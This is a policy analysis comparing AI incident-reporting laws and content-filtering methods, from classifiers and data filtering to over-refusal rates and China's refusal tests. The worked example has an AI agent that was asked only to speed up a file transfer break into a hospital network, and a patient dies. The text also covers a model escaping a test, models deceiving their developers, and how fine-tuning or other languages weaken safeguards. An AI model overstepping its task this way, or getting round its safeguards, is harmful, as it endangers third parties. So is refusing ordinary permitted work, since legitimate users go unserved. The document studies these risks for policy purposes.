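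### One accident under each law

Suppose that in March 2027 an American company with $20 billion in yearly revenue sells an AI agent built on a model above every computation threshold. The company released the model in January in Europe, the United States and South Korea. A customer asks the agent to speed up a slow file transfer. The agent finds a flaw in software that a hospital in Lyon also uses, breaks into the hospital's network and locks staff out of the patient records. An ambulance has to go to another hospital, and its patient dies. The hospital in Lyon restores its records two days later. On Monday morning, the company's engineers realise that their model was responsible.

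| Rule | Whom the company must tell | Time allowed | Largest fine for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| California and New York, while the incident still threatens lives | A suitable police or public safety agency | 24 hours | Same as the state's fine below |
| New York | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU Code of Practice | The AI Office | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death | 3% of turnover, here $600 million |
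| California | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | $1 million |
| South Korea | No fixed recipient or deadline for this event | None | 30 million won, for ignoring a ministry order |
| China | Nobody, since the company does not offer the service there | None | None |

The European deadline would be two days if the attack had caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. The hospital recovered, so the company could argue that the longer deadlines applied. But it would be unwise to rely on that argument in the first hours, when nobody yet knew whether the records could be recovered. The Code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

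The reporting deadlines also start at different points. New York's starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so, which stops a company from gaining time by investigating slowly. California's starts when the developer discovers the incident, but the law does not define discovery. EU cybersecurity law separately requires the hospital to send the national authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant attack. French authorities would therefore probably hear of the attack from the hospital before the AI Office heard from the developer, and the two reports would be most useful if someone matched them.

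If a Chinese company's AI agent attacked a hospital in China, the hospital would face the shortest reporting deadline. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 give operators of critical information infrastructure one hour to report a sufficiently serious cybersecurity incident, and most other network operators four hours. The rules cover attacks in general and do not specifically require information about the model.

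If the company in the example told nobody, California and New York could together fine it $2 million for a first failure to report in each state, which is 0.01% of its yearly revenue. The EU's maximum fine is 300 times as large. The EU would be unlikely to impose the maximum for a late report, and missing a deadline in the Code does not automatically break the Act, which requires only that companies report "without undue delay". Even so, the possible fines would give a board worried about embarrassment a financial reason to report to the EU, but very little reason to report to either state.

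From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that treat software as a product. Because the model went on sale after that date, the patient's family could seek damages for a defect without proving that the company had been careless. They would still have to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death, which is difficult when several systems failed in turn. California's and New York's safety laws give victims no right to sue, so they must rely on other laws. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, as happened in this case.

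Now suppose that the patient survives unharmed. The company would probably not have to report to California unless the agent had deceived it. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers four cases: loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights that injures someone, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. New York's definition of an incident is nearly identical. The EU's Code lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately, so the company would still have five days to report there.

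The Hugging Face breach exposed the same gap. It happened while California's law was in force, but it injured nobody. The law's deception clause excludes behaviour during a test designed to elicit it, and applies only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and lawyers could dispute whether that design covered escaping from the test. California may therefore not have required anyone to report the year's clearest warning about loss of control. Lawmakers could close the gap by adding unauthorised access to outside systems to the definition of a reportable incident, whether or not anyone is hurt.

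### Agreement and conflict

The European and American state laws share requirements that an international standard could adopt with little argument. They require developers to document how they manage severe risks, to assess a model before releasing it, to protect its weights, and to report serious accidents. They all also list weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among the dangers. South Korea's requirements broadly fit this pattern, and China's fit it least.

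Most of the differences make compliance more expensive but are not contradictions. A company can obey every reporting rule by working to the shortest deadline and sending each authority its own form. Khan observes that the EU Code, the state laws and the federal voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them would be a large drafting project. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise finds disagreement on key definitions and scope, and adds that such details have often held up legislation. An American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a discouraging precedent. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed it in 2022, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies had to report.

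Secrecy rules could bring American and European law into conflict. California lets a developer remove material from its published reports to protect US national security, while the European Commission can demand documents and access to the model itself. If the US government classified a test result that showed how a model broke into networks, the developer might be unable to give it to the Commission without breaking American law. Neither side's safety law settles which duty would prevail, and no technical standard could. The United States and the EU would need an agreement on sharing sensitive results.

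California's law requires a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates international standards, so a good international text could start to influence companies there without a new statute. For reporting, California can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own, and New York has a similar provision, but neither provision covers a report filed in Europe. Allowing a single early report to count in all three places would be a modest change, and a company would not have to file separate reports while it was still trying to shut an agent down.

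### Does Europe set the rules for everyone?

European law often spreads because global companies find it cheaper to follow one strict rule everywhere. There is some evidence of this for AI. Major American developers signed the Code of Practice, although Meta refused to in July 2025. The Commission can also impose the largest fines and, unlike the American states, can order a model off the market.

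Ziosi and colleagues credit California with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Many of the major developers had promised at Seoul to adopt safety frameworks before the EU's Code existed, and California's legislature noted in 2025 that the major developers had already adopted them voluntarily. It is therefore difficult to tell whether a company that publishes a framework today does so because of the EU, California or a promise it made before either could penalise it.

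Some duties under EU law benefit users outside Europe more than others. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so if it tests that model thoroughly or guards its weights better to comply with EU law, customers in Brazil and Kenya also benefit. It can limit its compliance with other duties to Europe. The AI Office receives a confidential report that a regulator in Nairobi may never see, and a developer can obey an order to withdraw a model in the EU while continuing to sell it elsewhere. A company can also delay a European release until the paperwork is ready, or not release the model in Europe at all. EU law is therefore becoming a partial default for how developers test and secure the models they sell in Europe, but it does much less to ensure that other countries learn about an accident or that developers withdraw a dangerous model there.

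## How are language models filtered, and how well does it work?

Most existing laws let developers choose their own safeguards, so users' protection depends largely on what filters can do. A good filter for content about weapons of mass destruction now adds little cost and takes skilled people many hours to get around. But filters block a good deal of legitimate science.

### Removing material from the training data

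*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step filter for training text. First, a program keeps any document with fewer than two terms associated with biological threats, such as "pathogen". More than 90% of documents passed this step. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, then classifies the remaining documents, and those it classifies as dangerous are removed. Simply removing every document that contains a forbidden word would throw out medical textbooks along with dangerous protocols. The second step used less than 1% of the computation that went into training.

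The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data. To be cautious, they used only the word search for the main stage of training, which removed about 8% of the documents. In one version, they used the second step in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the word search had flagged. The filtered models knew much less about biological threats and showed no apparent loss outside biology. They still showed substantial resistance to learning the removed material after further training on some 300 million tokens of relevant biology text, over 10,000 steps. Safeguards added after pre-training usually fail within several hundred steps of such training.

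Data filtering has two important gaps. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts but can still use them if someone supplies a document containing them. Filtering also seems to work poorly against bad behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas abusive language doesn't require specific knowledge. If they are right, data filtering suits a rule about pathogens much better than a rule about hate speech. Their evidence comes from small models and multiple-choice questions, so it does not establish how a frontier model would behave.

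The Chinese company Moonshot has tried something similar on a very large model. In October 2026 it announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian article *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from both the training text and the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

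The model therefore failed about twice as many tasks as it otherwise would have. But its predecessor had scored only 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*), so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. One likely reason is that hacking relies on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Another is that Moonshot started filtering late. Maier (2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) infers that the new model has the same base as its predecessor and differs mainly in its post-training. If so, the base had probably learned a lot about hacking before the filtering began, and the effects may be less durable than those O'Brien and colleagues found in models filtered from the start.

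### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training requires no extra computation when a customer uses the model, because the model itself produces the refusal. One variant, called circuit breaking, alters the model so that a harmful subject disrupts its internal processing. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, circuit breaking stopped models from using dangerous documents that someone supplied, which data filtering could not do. Models with both safeguards generally did best, but no combination resisted every attack.

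Circuit breaking also wore off when the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts a model to its own documents might therefore remove a safeguard without meaning to or noticing.

Refusal rates for harmful requests vary widely between developers. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić et al., 2026) tested 19 models on 15 requests for clearly harmful biological help, repeating each request five times. Seven models refused every time, and an eighth refused 96% of the time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused once in 75 attempts. These figures cover the whole service a customer reaches, including any separate filters, so they do not isolate the effect of training.

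Refusals often depend on the wording of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on hidden biological threats and on routine research. The models missed many of the threats and refused a significant share of the routine work, because their refusals followed the wording more closely than the underlying biology.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

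Anthropic screens requests and answers with programs called classifiers, which it builds from a "constitution", a written list of the content it wants to permit and forbid. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains that a language model uses this list to generate many artificial examples, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new examples. The first system had one classifier for requests and another that checked the answer as the model wrote it, so that it could stop a dangerous answer partway through.

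That system added about 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which made it hard to use widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor with three changes.

The first is to judge each answer together with the question, since an answer that looks harmless alone may be dangerous in context. Another is to check everything cheaply and send only suspicious exchanges to a better classifier. The last change makes the cheap check almost free. While a language model writes, it produces long lists of numbers that represent what it is processing. A "linear probe" multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for danger:

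score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are the model's internal numbers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Computing the score for one mid-sized model takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. The system averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single alarming word does not stop an answer.

In the final version, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. Anthropic paid testers to try to get detailed answers from each version to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious failure means one approach got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

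| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier design | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate checks on requests and answers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Question and answer judged together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two steps, without the probe | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

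Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design with different settings, so its refusal rate is lower than the 0.38% first reported. If the original's 23% overhead is a fair guide, the final version adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model. Cost is therefore no longer a good reason for a large developer not to use such a filter.

The evidence that the final version is also harder to beat is weaker. At the earlier design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious failures on average, but testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Still, testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and found no approach that worked on all eight questions. Outside the paid programme, experts with automated tools did find such approaches for the two-step version without the probe, so the final version may have held only because the right people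 have not yet tried to break it.

A probe works less well alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that theirs flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. In *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), the main probes blocked most of the harmless requests that shared a topic with harmful ones. Other classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests but missed many dangerous ones. Probes are better suited to a first check than a final one because they can detect that a conversation concerns pathogens much more easily than whether the person asking works on vaccines.

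### Why a 95% filter mostly raises false alarms

Very few users want to build a weapon, so even an accurate filter flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are dangerous, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It catches 95 dangerous conversations and raises about 50,000 false alarms:

- true alarms: 100 × 0.95 = 95
- false alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.005 ≈ 50,000

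About one flagged conversation in 530 is dangerous. At two minutes each, a person would need nearly 1,700 hours to read all the flagged conversations.

If a second, independent filter of equal quality checks only the flagged conversations, it keeps about 90 of the 95 true alarms (95%) and 250 of the 50,000 false ones (0.5%). The same person could read the remaining alarms in about 11 hours, and more than a quarter of them would be real. The second filter would also miss about five more conversations, for a total of about ten.

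This depends heavily on the filters making independent mistakes. If both filters react to the word "toxin", the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes. Even if it repeated only one in ten, 5,000 false alarms would remain instead of 250. Pairing a probe with a separate classifier helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, so the probe and classifier could correct some of each other's errors.

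A developer that advertises a 95% detection rate without giving the refusal rate leaves out the number that matters most to ordinary users. On a service with 10 million conversations, a refusal rate of 0.05% would block about 5,000 of them, and a rate of 0.38% would block 38,000.

### Matching known illegal images

Many language models now accept images, and some products also create them. To detect known images of child sexual abuse, services can use a much older technique, which compares digital fingerprints, or "hashes". Specialist organisations keep lists of fingerprints computed from images that investigators have already identified. The service computes the fingerprint of each uploaded image and looks for a match. Some fingerprints still match after someone has resized or slightly altered the picture. A developer can run the same check on images it collects for training.

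Matching takes little computing power and produces far fewer false alarms than classifiers do, because the program only has to recognise a particular picture, not judge what it means. But it can't recognise new images, including those an AI system has just generated, and it doesn't cover text, so services need classifiers for both.

The developer cannot tell from a fingerprint what the original picture showed, so it also has to trust whoever keeps the list. This is reasonable for material that is illegal almost everywhere, but riskier for anything contested.

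### Action on accounts

Monitoring an account across conversations can make even a weak filter useful. Suppose a filter catches 30% of dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. A user with 20 dangerous conversations would have about a 96% chance of being flagged at least three times, compared with about one in 7,500 for a user with 20 harmless conversations. The developer could investigate only the accounts with at least three flags.

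Some harmless users are more likely to be flagged than others. A virologist or a security tester may set off the filter every day for the same innocent reason, so a rule that suspends users after repeated flags would tend to remove the people who defend against these dangers. Developers have responded with verified access, which gives looser filters to users who prove who they are.

*Permission Denied* (2026), a study of AI agents that write code, found that OpenAI's service sometimes responded to security-themed tasks with a warning that directed users who had not enrolled in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to do so. The warning appeared in 43 trials of GPT-5.6 Sol and ended 18 of them. A similar message from Anthropic's service appeared in 38 trials of Claude Opus 5 and ended all of them. The researchers counted the trials that ended this way as failures, since a customer would not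 have got the work done.

Verified access takes staff time and requires users to give up some privacy. The developer must also decide who counts as a legitimate researcher, which is harder to do fairly when the applicant is a small laboratory in a country where the developer has no office. Account monitoring has gaps because new accounts have no history, and a developer that sells its model through another company's app may be unable to tell the app's users apart.

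### Harmless requests that models refuse

How serious over-refusal looks depends on whose requests a researcher counts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because the collection can still contain harmful requests.

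*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined how often language models refuse to help people defending computer systems. All 2,390 conversations came from an authorised cyber defence competition, so every refusal was a mistake. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such words. Explaining that the work was authorised did not remove the effect.

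*RefusalBench* used 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The task stayed the same within each set, but the target changed from an ordinary human protein to one from a dangerous microbe, and then to a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. The models refused a fifth of the requests about ordinary human proteins.

| Requests | Share refused overall | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
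| Ordinary chatbot prompts (*Beam Model Technical Report*) | – | 2.3% to 4.3% |
| Authorised cyber defence (*Defensive Refusal Bias*) | 12.2% | 6.6% to 19.5% |
| Work on ordinary human proteins (*RefusalBench*) | 20.0% | 0% to 91.5% |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the harmless protein requests and 95.3% of the riskiest group, so it hardly distinguished between them. Grok 4.20 refused 3.0% of the harmless group and 81.7% of the riskiest, a gap of almost 79 percentage points and the widest of any model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and its predecessor both refused every request in the riskiest group, but the newer version's stricter policy raised refusals of the harmless group from 33% to 77%.

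Weidener and colleagues are only partly right to treat a wide gap as a sign of good judgement. Even the requests in their riskiest group have a legitimate research purpose. For example, designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be a step towards an antidote, so a model that helps with such a request hasn't necessarily failed. The results for ordinary human proteins are easier to interpret, because almost nobody would defend refusing those requests.

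Over-refusal persists in newer models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Fable 5 refused questions on anatomy and pharmacology from medical licensing exams, and standard cases of inherited metabolic disease. Anthropic had reported that its biology and chemistry classifier affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Both findings can be true, because medical questions make up a small part of all traffic. But a hospital can't learn much from an average across all users about how often the model would refuse its questions. A standard that limited over-refusal would need separate figures for medicine, biology and computer security.

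### Safeguards in other languages

Developers do most of their safety training in English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, notes that most safety tests cover only 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Tests for weapons and advanced hacking risks are especially concentrated in English.

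*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of this problem by the international network of AI institutes. Led by Singapore, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including French and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get a model to break its rules. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

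On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of their English results. They were weakest at resisting attempts to get around their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave an acceptable answer only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in other languages, and their English results were about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 for the other.

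The institutes also had a third language model judge the answers, and it disagreed with the human judges in 18.9% of Japanese cases and 15.0% of Telugu ones. Often the answer began with a warning and then gave the harmful information, and the model passed it because of the warning. A regulator that relied on automated grading could therefore approve a filter that doesn't work in Japanese. Whether a prompt tests for a legal violation also depends on local law. Canada's institute pointed out that a prompt meant to test copyright violation didn't involve one in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's poems are out of copyright.

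*Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, the Australian government's account of the testing exercise, first appeared in February 2025. The exercise used only two models, both now old, and a single run for most languages.

In a larger study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million responses in ten languages from models by five developers, at several settings for randomness. Across the 61 combinations of model and setting, attacks succeeded between 2.3% and 28.1% of the time. Twenty-two combinations were less safe in English than in languages with little training data. Most of these involved Grok models, against which attacks succeeded 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the question explained only about 2% of the Grok models' safe answers.

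Models responded less consistently in languages with little training data, so the same model might refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also found that requests near the border between safe and unsafe caused both missed refusals and unnecessary ones. Making a model stricter in Swahili could therefore reduce missed refusals but increase unnecessary ones. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that it is unclear whether the model or the separate classifiers fail more often outside English. A tester who sees only the finished service can't tell which one to repair.

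### What remains when the weights are public

| Safeguard | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|
| Data filtering | Remains, but users can supply the missing knowledge or train the model further |
| Refusal training | Remains at first; a few hundred steps of further training can remove it |
| Classifiers | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds them |
| Image matching | Gone, unless whoever runs the copy adds it |
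| Action on accounts | Gone, unless a company offers the copy as a service |

Companies that run open-weight models for others can still be required to filter requests and answers. This matters most for very large models, because most people will use them through a hosting company. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 Nvidia H100 chips. A small model can run on a laptop without a hosting company, and a serious attacker could rent chips and run a large one privately.

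For those cases, a rule has to apply before the model is published, as the EU's risk duties for the most capable open models already do. The most promising requirement is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data and then test how well the filtering withstands further training. The rule would have to specify how much further training testers may use and how much dangerous knowledge the model may show afterwards. Developers would also need to know the rule before they train a model, because filtering the data later means training the model again from the start.

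O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this protection is limited. Their 10,000 steps of further training took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which many people could afford. They expect good data to be the larger obstacle, since the harmless substitute they used and its associated tests had cost its makers more than $200,000. That expense would probably deter a hobbyist but might not deter a well-funded group.

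Such a duty is harder to apply to hacking because the skill is so close to ordinary programming. Moonshot has said that it does not want to publish weights that raise the absolute limit of cyber ability, which is different from trying to remove that ability altogether. A rule could adopt Moonshot's aim and require each developer to publish its scores with and without the filter, as Moonshot did. But the limit would then depend on the least careful developer, because once one company published a more dangerous model, every other company could match it without breaking the rule.

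## What content must models already refuse, remove or label?

Most developers decide for themselves how strictly to filter help with weapons and hacking, but governments leave them less choice about other content. China requires companies to test a chatbot's refusals before releasing it to the public, the European Union requires marks on generated text and pictures, and almost every country punishes people who share sexual images of children.

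Lawmakers wrote most duties to remove content for social networks, which store what their users post. Those duties apply once someone has published the content, whereas a duty to refuse applies before a model produces any. A chatbot writes new material and often shows it to only one person, so the older laws may not cover it.

### China's list of 31 risks

China's 2023 interim measures for generative AI require companies to uphold "core socialist values". They forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms national security or the country's image, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred or obscenity, or spreads false and harmful information. A company that finds illegal output must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The measures don't specify how well a filter has to work.

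A national standards committee, TC260, supplied the missing detail in February 2024 in a technical document, TC260-003. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, the document set a clear standard for the security assessment that Article 17 of the measures requires. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed and took effect on 1 November 2025. Its English translation, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud among the standard's drafters, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

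The letters "GB/T" mark the standard as a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions explains that a recommended standard becomes mandatory in practice when the Cyberspace Administration relies on it. Services must pass this standard's tests to complete their filing.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, terrorism, pornography, false and harmful information |
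| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaks of trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, use of a person's likeness without permission |
| Failures in specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance |

ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* argues that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line". Only some of the 31 risks are political, and many of the others, such as defamation and copyright infringement, would be familiar to a European lawyer. But the keyword requirements support ChinaTalk's reading. Companies must keep a library of at least 10,000 forbidden or suspicious keywords, with at least 200 for each risk in the socialist-values group and 100 for each kind of discrimination.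 The standard sets no minimum for keywords about commercial violations or other people's rights.

The 2024 document, TC260-003, addressed frontier safety by telling developers to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware, or help to make biological or chemical weapons, though it gave no details. ChinaTalk found that the draft national standard dropped this passage. The final version's list of 31 risks does not name these dangers either, so China's refusal tests, the most exact of any country discussed here, do not specifically cover them.

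### How the tests work

Testing starts with the training data. Before collecting text or images from a source, a company must check a random sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy". It must check again after collection and then filter everything it keeps, using keywords, classifiers or human reviewers.

The company also builds its own banks of test questions. One bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and a third has at least 500 that it should answer. The company must update the question banks every month and the keyword library every week. Assessors then draw samples and apply these pass marks:

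| What assessors check | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data of each type | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
| The model's answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | 90% free of all 31 risks |
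| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The main text of the standard sets the 90% mark for answers, but the refusal percentages appear only in an appendix of reference methods. The main text tells companies to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out illegal content, and to answer all others.

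Suppose that assessors draw exactly 300 questions from each refusal bank:

- questions to refuse: 0.95 × 300 = 285, so the model needs at least 285 refusals
- questions to answer: 0.05 × 300 = 15, so the model may refuse at most 15

A chatbot that refuses 290 of the forbidden questions still fails if it also refuses 20 of the permitted ones, which is too many. A chatbot also fails if it answers every permitted question but refuses only 284 of the forbidden ones, because the minimum is 285.

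The samples are small enough for luck to affect the result. A model that in the long run refuses 95% of forbidden questions would pass that half of the test only slightly more than half the time. If it also refuses 5% of permitted questions, its chance of passing both halves is about one in three. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions would still pass the first half about one time in ten, while one that refuses 97% would nearly always pass. A company that wants to pass reliably therefore has to aim well above the required standard.

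The cap on refusals is a good idea that other countries could copy, since over-refusal is common and no other law compared here sets a numerical limit on it. China applies the cap to politically delicate subjects. The permitted questions must cover its political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other topics, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss China. But the answers must also avoid harming the national image. Together, these requirements push models towards giving an approved account of these subjects instead of refusing to answer.

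A specialised model may have to refuse harmless questions that a general chatbot must answer. The maker of a cooking assistant, for example, may leave Chinese history out of the questions its model should answer, but must then include history among the questions the model should refuse.

### After the launch, and the limits of self-testing

The duties continue once people start using the service. The company must screen what users type, have enough human monitors for the size of the service, and announce in advance that it will suspend service to those who repeatedly enter forbidden material. A model that runs on a phone or laptop must carry its own keyword filter, keep safety logs, and update its keyword list when the device goes online. Few other rules try to keep a filter attached to a model on the user's device. The rule can work for an app that a company controls, but not for open weights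 that people run with their own software.

It is harder to judge how much the tests achieve. The company writes the questions itself, and the standard encourages it to train the model against risky questions, so a high score may partly reflect that training. With a 90% pass mark, a model can also pass despite giving up to 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000. In a note to the translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the government can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so hard and release new models so quickly. CSET's overview, *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, adds that other countries widely recognise some of the listed risks, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information.

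China also requires labels under a separate standard, GB 45438-2025, which has been mandatory since September 2025. The standard calls for both visible labels and information hidden in the file.

### Labels in the European Union

The EU has no list of topics that a chatbot must refuse. Its broadest content rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, requires companies that provide generative AI to mark the text, images, sound and video it produces so that software can detect that they are artificial. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, a realistic fake of a person, place or event, must disclose that it is artificial. Professional users must also disclose when AI wrote text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

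These duties began on 2 August 2026, but companies whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small companies.

The European Commission has not found any one technique that meets the Act's requirements on its own. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* concludes that companies need several layers of marking, such as hidden file information combined with another kind of mark. Text is the hardest to mark. An image file can carry a record of its origin, but plain text loses any such record when copied into an email. A developer can instead adjust the model's word choices to leave a statistical pattern, but rewriting the text weakens it.

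The EU has published a voluntary code of practice on labelling, which works much like the one for frontier models. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have formally judged the code adequate for showing compliance. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 are not binding either. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that they came out less than two weeks before the duties began, which left little time to change a product.

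### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. The deadline for compliance is the end of December, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

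OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks that the service poses to elections, public health, children and other interests, and pay for independent audits. It must also let approved researchers study its data. The DSA does not tell OpenAI which lawful answers to block. A company that finds its chatbot gives poor voting information could improve its sources, add a warning, or direct users to an election authority.

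Nobody yet knows how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that many conversations involve no web search, but argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment. This seems the better reading, since the same model writes the answer whether or not it searches first. But the Commission has designated parts of services before, including Snapchat's social network but not its private messages.

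The DSA also limits what governments can demand. Under Article 8, they cannot place a general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to search actively for illegal activity. Authorities can still order a company to remove a particular illegal item, and companies may monitor voluntarily. The protection fits a search engine, which leads users to other people's pages, better than it fits a chatbot, whose sentences the company's own model writes. A law that required checks on outputs might therefore be more compatible with Article 8 than one that required a company to read every user's messages.

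### Europe's ban on sexual deepfakes

Two new prohibitions in the AI Act come closest to a duty to refuse. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, bans AI systems that create realistic sexual or intimate images, video or sound of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. It also bans systems that create child sexual abuse material. Both bans began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

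An app built to undress people is illegal outright. A general image generator breaks the law only if its maker lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it without significant technical changes. The maker therefore does not have to stop every attempt, but it must correct misuse that it sees or that people report.

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) suggests cleaning the training data, training models to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, limiting use, and detecting abuse. These safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the likelihood of the banned material, so the standard will rise as filters improve, without a new law. The law sets no acceptable failure rate, so a company cannot calculate in advance whether it complies, as companies can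 under China's rules.

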